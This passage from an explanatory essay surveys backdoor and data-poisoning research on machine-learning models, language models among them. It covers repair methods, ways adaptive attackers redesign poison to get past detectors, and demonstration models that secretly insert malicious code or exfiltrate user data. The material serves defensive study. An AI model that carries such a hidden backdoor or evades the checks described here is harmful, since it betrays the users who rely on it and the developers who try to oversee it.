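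Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Choudhary and colleagues note that other researchers have used it to design undetectable backdoors for arbitrary networks, including language models, but that it remains impractical. Kaneko concludes that this obstacle does not arise for poisoned labels, because an attacker who can only supply labels cannot choose the function directly.

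Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in 2025 that a developer can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor even if no test can detect it. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, such as a price that adds up the costs of several parts. For any $r$, a correct model $f$ then satisfies

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

The developer picks $r$ at random, uses the model to compute the two values on the right and subtracts them. If $r$ varies widely enough, $x+r$ looks as random as $r$, so neither input is likely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the corrected answer is wrong at most about 2% of the time, even if the attacker chose $x$. Repeating the calculation with other values of $r$ and taking the most common answer makes errors even rarer.

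The method works only when the correct answers follow a known pattern, and it doesn't rely on any property of the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also covered polynomials and some other regular functions, but nobody knows a comparable formula for recognising a traffic light or writing a good reply.

In a 2022 study, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to every input, which can disrupt a trigger even if nobody has found it. This works only if the developer knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who expects the noise can use a larger change, and enough noise to disrupt that change might make the model useless.

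### Repairs reported in 2026

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab (Antipov, November 2026), reported that researchers had developed three ways to counter backdoors. In some tests, two of these methods had cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%. One of the two works during training, so it cannot repair a finished model. It steers the malicious behaviour into a separate part of the network, which the developer then switches off. The other removes backdoors from adapters, small sets of extra weights that people add to a large model to suit it to a task.

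The article gives no figure for the third method, from Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026). Li and Kim make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. For each copy, they also train a partner on the same clean data but without the new backdoor. Subtracting the partner's weights from the copy's largely cancels what the two share, including the original backdoor. The parts of the network that change in the same way in every pair presumably link triggers to behaviour in general. Li and Kim suppress those parts in the suspect model, then briefly retrain it to restore its fluency.

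They report that this removes several kinds of backdoor from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters while preserving the models' general abilities. Their preliminary tests also show why cutting out a small part of a network is not enough. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor survived until they undid the poisoned changes to one type of layer in at least 12 consecutive blocks of the network. Nearly any of the remaining blocks could still set it off.

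In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the developer plants a known backdoor in the suspect model and then removes it with further training. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, because the two share internal mechanisms.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, examined repairs to adapters more closely. Many of these repairs look for the direction in which a trigger pushes the adapter's output, and remove that direction from its weights. If $B$ is one of the adapter's two weight matrices and $u$ is the direction, the repaired matrix is

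$$B' = (I-uu^\top)B$$

On one standard test, this cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero. The developer could find almost the same direction without knowing the trigger, by adding harmless phrases such as "thank you" to prompts.

Fu and Gao then trained the repaired adapters for one pass on five poisoned examples. This brought the backdoor's success rate back to between 91.7% and 100% for most existing repair methods, including the adapter repair by Antipov, Li and Kim. The repairs had blocked the backdoor but left traces that made it easy to relearn.

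A second pass through the same five examples also planted the backdoor in a clean model, so the traces saved the attacker only one pass. They matter to a developer who keeps training the model on untrusted data, but the backdoor's success rate stays at zero if nobody poisons the repaired model again. Fu and Gao's own repair, which also strengthens harmless directions in the adapter, held the rate to zero after one pass and 43% after two in their larger test of a small model.

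All these researchers could measure success because they knew the trigger. A developer who repairs a model without finding the trigger cannot run the same test, and cannot tell from the model's normal behaviour alone whether the backdoor is gone.

Other attempts at repair have failed. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal responses in a chosen direction while they ran. Directions computed without the trigger did no better than random ones. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a developer would have to find the trigger first.

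Even knowing which parts of a network respond to the trigger may not be enough to repair it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

Removing parts of the network at random or by size is a cruder option, and its effect depends on the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, components that relate the words of a prompt to each other, the success rate of backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made a model's tone negative worked more often after the researchers removed 90% of the network's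 parts than before, even though the models then scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

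## What a motivated attacker changes

Researchers usually test detectors and repairs on backdoors that they planted themselves with published methods. A motivated attacker can read about these defences and change the poison to evade them. Honest annotators make mistakes that serve no purpose, and vandals may lose interest once an editor undoes the damage, but a motivated attacker chooses a goal and keeps trying for as long as the likely gain justifies the effort.

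Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also describe attackers as weighing costs against benefits. If success is worth $V$ to the attacker, an attempt that costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $s$ is profitable on average when $sV > C$. Suppose a company's stolen credentials are worth 100,000 dollars and each attempt to poison its data costs 500 dollars. A defence that stops 99% of attempts still leaves an average return of 1,000 dollars per attempt, twice the cost. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. Real attempts are seldom independent, however. A defence that stops one version of an attack will often stop the next, and each failure may give the attacker away.

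### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Suppose a developer uses a training procedure $T$ that includes a defence. In the simplest test, researchers take poison $P_0$ that somebody designed against ordinary training, add it to the honest data $D$, and measure how well the resulting model serves the attacker, $G(T(D\cup P_0))$. A motivated attacker would look for the poison that works best against $T$ itself, and

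$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} G\big(T(D\cup P)\big)\;\ge\;G\big(T(D\cup P_0)\big)$$

The simple test therefore gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, and the true figure can be much higher. Koh and colleagues found that the filters they tested stopped all the earlier attacks they tried, but failed against poison designed to pass them.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences from leading conferences and found that the designers had almost never tested them against attackers who knew the defence. Most designers had used only older attacks that give the poisoned examples wrong labels, usually with simple, visible triggers. Over 73% had tested their defences on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Abad and colleagues then retested some of the defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, and many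 of the published results did not hold up.

Defences often fail because they look for one side effect of a backdoor, which an attacker can suppress. *TED-LaST* (2025) gives several examples. One defence, STRIP, overlays other pictures on a suspicious one and checks whether the model's confidence stays unusually high, which may indicate that a trigger is determining the answer. An attacker can train the backdoor to produce lower confidence. Another defence, TeCo, degrades a picture, for example by blurring it, and checks whether the model's answers change in an unusual way. An attacker can train the backdoor to respond to degraded pictures as a normal model would.

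A fair adaptive test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and lets the attacker use it to search for poison that gets past the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google study of hostile instructions hidden in what a model reads, recommends the same approach and warns that simpler tests overstate security. The test must also be fair to the developer, so it should not give the attacker powers the defence was never meant to withstand. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the defence relies on part of the network learning the poisoned examples early, so the attacker designs a faint trigger that the network learns slowly. This attacker knows the clean data and the type of network, but cannot interfere with training after releasing the poisoned data.

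Researchers also have to check that the redesigned poison still works on an undefended model. The attacker who tried to evade Dey and Islam's label check mostly succeeded, but the backdoor became so weak that there was little left for the check to prevent. Without a test on an undefended model, nobody could have told whether the defence or the attacker's attempt to evade it had reduced the success rate.

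Vassilev and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, and say that new defences often look very powerful until somebody tries an attack the designers had not foreseen. If the designers fail to break their own defence, that is some evidence that it is secure, but it would be stronger evidence if the failed attempt came from a rival team with a reason to succeed.

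### Who moves last

The optimal defence has to do well against an attacker who sees it and then chooses the worst poison. In practice the order is often the reverse, because the poison has to be in the data before training starts, and the developer can choose or change the training procedure afterwards. With $R$ as the harm the model does,

$$\max_{P}\min_{T} R\big(T(D\cup P)\big)\;\le\;\min_{T}\max_{P} R\big(T(D\cup P)\big)$$

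On the left, the developer picks the best response to each poison, while on the right, the attacker picks the best response to each training procedure. Suppose one filter catches only visible patches and another catches only faint patterns. An attacker who knows the developer will use the first filter plants a faint pattern. An attacker who has already published pictures with a visible patch cannot change them, so the attack fails if the developer uses the first filter.

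The left side is too favourable to the developer because it assumes that they know which poison they are facing. A real developer sees only the mixture of honest and poisoned data. But they can run every filter that exists by the time they train, including filters invented after the attacker published the poison.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied a case where this order decided the outcome. The "attackers" were people protecting their privacy, and the "victim" was a company that trains a facial recognition system on photographs from the web. Two tools, Fawkes and LowKey, let people make faint changes to their pictures before posting them. A system trained on the altered pictures is supposed to misidentify those people in unaltered ones, such as pictures from a security camera.

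The experiments used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity altered all of their training pictures, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 celebrities. An ordinary system misidentified people who used the tools 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who did not. The company could then respond in two ways.

A facial recognition company could adapt to the two tools that alter people's pictures to prevent recognition. Because both tools are public, the company can run other people's pictures through them and train its system to treat the altered and original versions of a face alike. A system trained this way recognised the tools' users as reliably as everyone else. A separate detector found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered.

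Whoever trains the face recognition model could also wait for better models. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, released in April 2021, made the model it was designed against fail every time. It did not work against MagFace, a face recognition method published a month earlier. LowKey did work against MagFace, but failed against a version of the public image-and-text model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. Updating Fawkes did not help people who had used an older version. When half of a person's pictures had been altered with the first version of Fawkes and half with version 1.0, even the model that version 1.0 was designed against misidentified them only 6% of the time.

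Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because each picture has to withstand every future model and nobody can withdraw it. Their tests used tidy datasets with one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. They also counted only the system's top match, which may have made the task harder, since the police might be content with a list of 50 candidates.

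The company had advantages that a developer facing a backdoor may lack. It had a copy of the attacker's tool, knew which task the poison was meant to disrupt, and could measure its success on ordinary pictures. It also needed very little clean data, since one unaltered picture of a person was enough to undo most of the protection. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, and there may be no clean examples that contain its trigger. Whoever plants a backdoor also needs it to work on only one model for a while, whereas a face has to stay hidden for decades.

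A developer can act after the attacker, but this helps only if the developer checks the model again. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work on a finished model, so developers could apply new defences to models they released years ago. But someone has to apply them, and people who downloaded a copy may never hear of the result. A developer may also change the model later without addressing the attack. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the developer trained on clean data after the poisoning, but this training was not aimed at the backdoor and did not remove it.

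An attacker who can keep contributing data can adapt to the defender's current model. A facial recognition company can avoid this by ignoring new pictures and relying on old ones, because a face at 30 still resembles the same face at 20. The developer of a spam filter has to keep training on new messages, because last year's messages are a poor guide to this year's spam. Each update gives the attacker another chance to poison the training data, and the attacker can test against the current filter first.

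A backdoor attacker acts again after training, when they use the trigger. If they can query the finished model, they can check whether the backdoor survived before they take any risk. Fawkes users could not check their results this way because they had no access to the company's system. In an evasion attack, the attacker acts last because the developer has to release a model before anyone can design a hostile input for it.

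### Intent, attempt and effect

Reports of real poisoning often fail to distinguish between what people hoped to do, what they did, and what happened to a deployed model. The table separates these for three older incidents and two cases from 2026.

| Case | Intent | Attempt | Effect on a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | Make it post offensive messages | Users talked to it on Twitter | Clear: Microsoft took it down within a day |
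| Gmail spam filter, around 2016 | Get malicious mail past the filter | Attackers sent millions of emails | No measured effect reported |
| VirusTotal malware service | Have one family of ransomware misclassified | Someone submitted many near-copies of it | Incident recorded, extent unclear |
| Online "poison AI" movement, 2026 | Make chatbots unreliable | People publish corrupted material in protest | None shown |
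| Low-cost experiment, July 2026 | Show how cheap a backdoor is | A researcher retrained an open model herself | None: no outside user was involved |

The older incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involved systems that kept learning after release. They show that people will poison a system when it is easy and they have a reason to, but they are weaker evidence about models that train once on a fixed dataset. The users who poisoned Tay needed no knowledge of machine learning and did not hide what they were doing.

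TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing group that wants future chatbots to learn from so much misleading material that they become useless. The damage from an indiscriminate attack like this depends on the poisoned share of the data, so scattered protesters would have to produce an enormous amount of text. Artists already have public tools for altering their pictures to protect their copyright. Vassilev and colleagues warn that people with worse intentions could use such tools for large attacks on image data. But developers can study a public tool as easily as the company in the facial recognition experiments could.

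In an experiment from July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open model in about an hour for less than 100 dollars, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Paxton-Fear lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate at the software firm Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) ("The cost of poisoning AI is frighteningly low").

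Antipov reports that Paxton-Fear first taught the model a new style of writing code, and it kept to that style even when told to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subjects. She found larger models easier to change than smaller ones.

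Ten examples is a small number, but Paxton-Fear chose all the training data and ran the training. Someone who slips ten examples into another developer's dataset doesn't have that control. The experiment is good evidence of what it takes to make a poisoned model. To harm anyone with that model, an attacker would still have to persuade people to download it and use its code without checking it.

AISLE reported that its five backdoored models required similarly few resources. Each took one person between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. According to Antipov, David Kaplan of the security firm Origin built a model that, while working on drug development, secretly emailed a user's data to someone else. These were also demonstrations, and the people who made them work for companies that sell security.

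### The case for worrying less

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out whether real attackers would have the access that researchers assume. All six attacks they considered, including poisoning and backdoors, were possible in some of the respondents' companies. But outsiders could usually alter far less training data than academic attacks require. In one example, an attacker can access 1% of a company's data, which is too little for most published attacks.

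That was in 2023, before Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made language models output gibberish by poisoning just 0.00016% of the training data. Limited access to training data is therefore less reassuring than it was, at least for language models and simple behaviours. Grosse and colleagues had noted that some attacks already worked with small amounts of data. They surveyed volunteers, recruited partly through their own contacts and online groups, so we can't infer from the survey how common each kind of access is across the industry.

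Attackers also have easier options. Grosse and colleagues cite work that found real attacks do not yet need to be as complex as those in academic papers. A thief who wants passwords can send a phishing email, and someone who wants to run code on a developer's computer can put ordinary malware in a model's files, as some attackers already have.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies would lose money by making their models resistant to attack. They mention a 2022 survey of poisoning research that marked no examples from real life. Their main argument is a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of its predictions that someone attacks, $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary error and $c_a$ the cost of a successful attack. They assume that every attack on the ordinary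 model succeeds, while the resistant model is no more likely to be wrong under attack than otherwise. Leaving aside the cost of training, their equation implies that the resistant model is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of predictions are under attack, and all errors are equally harmful. If every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none succeeds against a resistant one, the resistant model does less harm only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means it must be more than 94.05% accurate. If only one prediction in a million is under attack, and a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, even a loss of 0.01 percentage points is too much.

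This argument is strong for a shop that recommends products or a company that sorts its own documents. It is weaker where one successful attack can do enormous damage. If a successful attack does a million times as much damage as an ordinary error, one attack in a million predictions justifies a loss of about 47 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude, and that some companies need resistant models. Their calculation also treats $p$ as fixed, but someone with a backdoor can choose when to use it, and will presumably use it when an error would hurt the victim most.

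They also estimate that resistant training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That estimate comes from work on evasion, and Geiping and colleagues' tests showed that defences against poisoning can take much less computation.

### How much the lack of known cases proves

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reported no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep sells security software and has an interest in alarming its readers, which makes this finding somewhat more credible. But the paper also reported that there is no reliable way to detect a backdoor planted by poisoning, so the lack of evidence is hard to interpret.

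Suppose that $k$ models in use have backdoors and that each backdoor has a probability $d$ of becoming public. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody has heard of any is

$$(1-d)^k$$

If $d$, the chance that any given backdoor becomes known, is 50%, ten backdoors would almost certainly have produced at least one known case. If $d$ is 1%, there could be 50 backdoors and still a 61% chance of no known case. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against attacks that are easy to notice, such as the one on Tay, but weak evidence against attacks designed to stay hidden.

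AISLE's models show how low $d$ can be. They inserted a potentially malicious payload every time they were asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Most users would never see anything wrong. Those who did might assume a flaw in the code was accidental, since models make many mistakes.

The sceptics can reply that a backdoor is worth nothing until somebody uses it, and that using it leaves traces. A command that downloads a program has to include an address, and stolen credentials eventually turn up in someone else's possession. If criminals were using backdoors on a large scale, investigators would probably have traced some break-ins to a model by now. This argument doesn't rule out a backdoor that its owner is saving for a single occasion, though the lack of evidence is no reason to believe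 that such backdoors exist. A developer still has to judge the risk from what an attacker could do and would gain.

### What official guidance promises

Vassilev and colleagues wrote voluntary guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2025. They deliberately let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and they expect different things from defences depending on the attack.

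Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance tests. Targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against", and researchers have proved an impossibility result about defending against attacks on a whole group of similar inputs. Vassilev and colleagues suggest restricting who can change the data and keeping provenance records to reduce some of the risk. They also mention differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model but can lower accuracy.

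Researchers have found that filters against backdoors work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, and worse against stealthy poison. An attacker therefore has to trade success against the risk of detection. Tools that reconstruct triggers mostly assume a fixed pattern, and some classifiers that recognise poisoned models need thousands of other models to learn from. Once somebody has noticed an attack, poison forensics can trace it to the training examples responsible, which limits the damage and may expose the attacker.

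Because so few security proofs are available, Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible". They still recommend testing models against attacks before release, which can close off many routes and make an attack require more than the attacker is able or willing to do. But they advise organisations that rely on models for important decisions to consider other precautions as well.

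Raising the cost of an attack stops only the attackers who cannot or will not pay it. Suppose filters, identity checks and account limits raise the cost of a working backdoor from $100 to $50,000. That deters a bored student and most protesters, but not a criminal group that expects to earn a million dollars or a government that wants access to another country's software. A developer who relies on cost to deter attacks has to estimate how much a successful attack is worth to the most determined attacker they face, and that value grows as people trust the model with more.

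A certified defence, by contrast, rules out some attacks. If the vote of 50 models is certified to withstand ten inserted examples, no choice of ten examples can change the result. But an attacker who inserts more may still succeed, so the developer also has to limit how much data any one person can supply, even through many accounts or websites.
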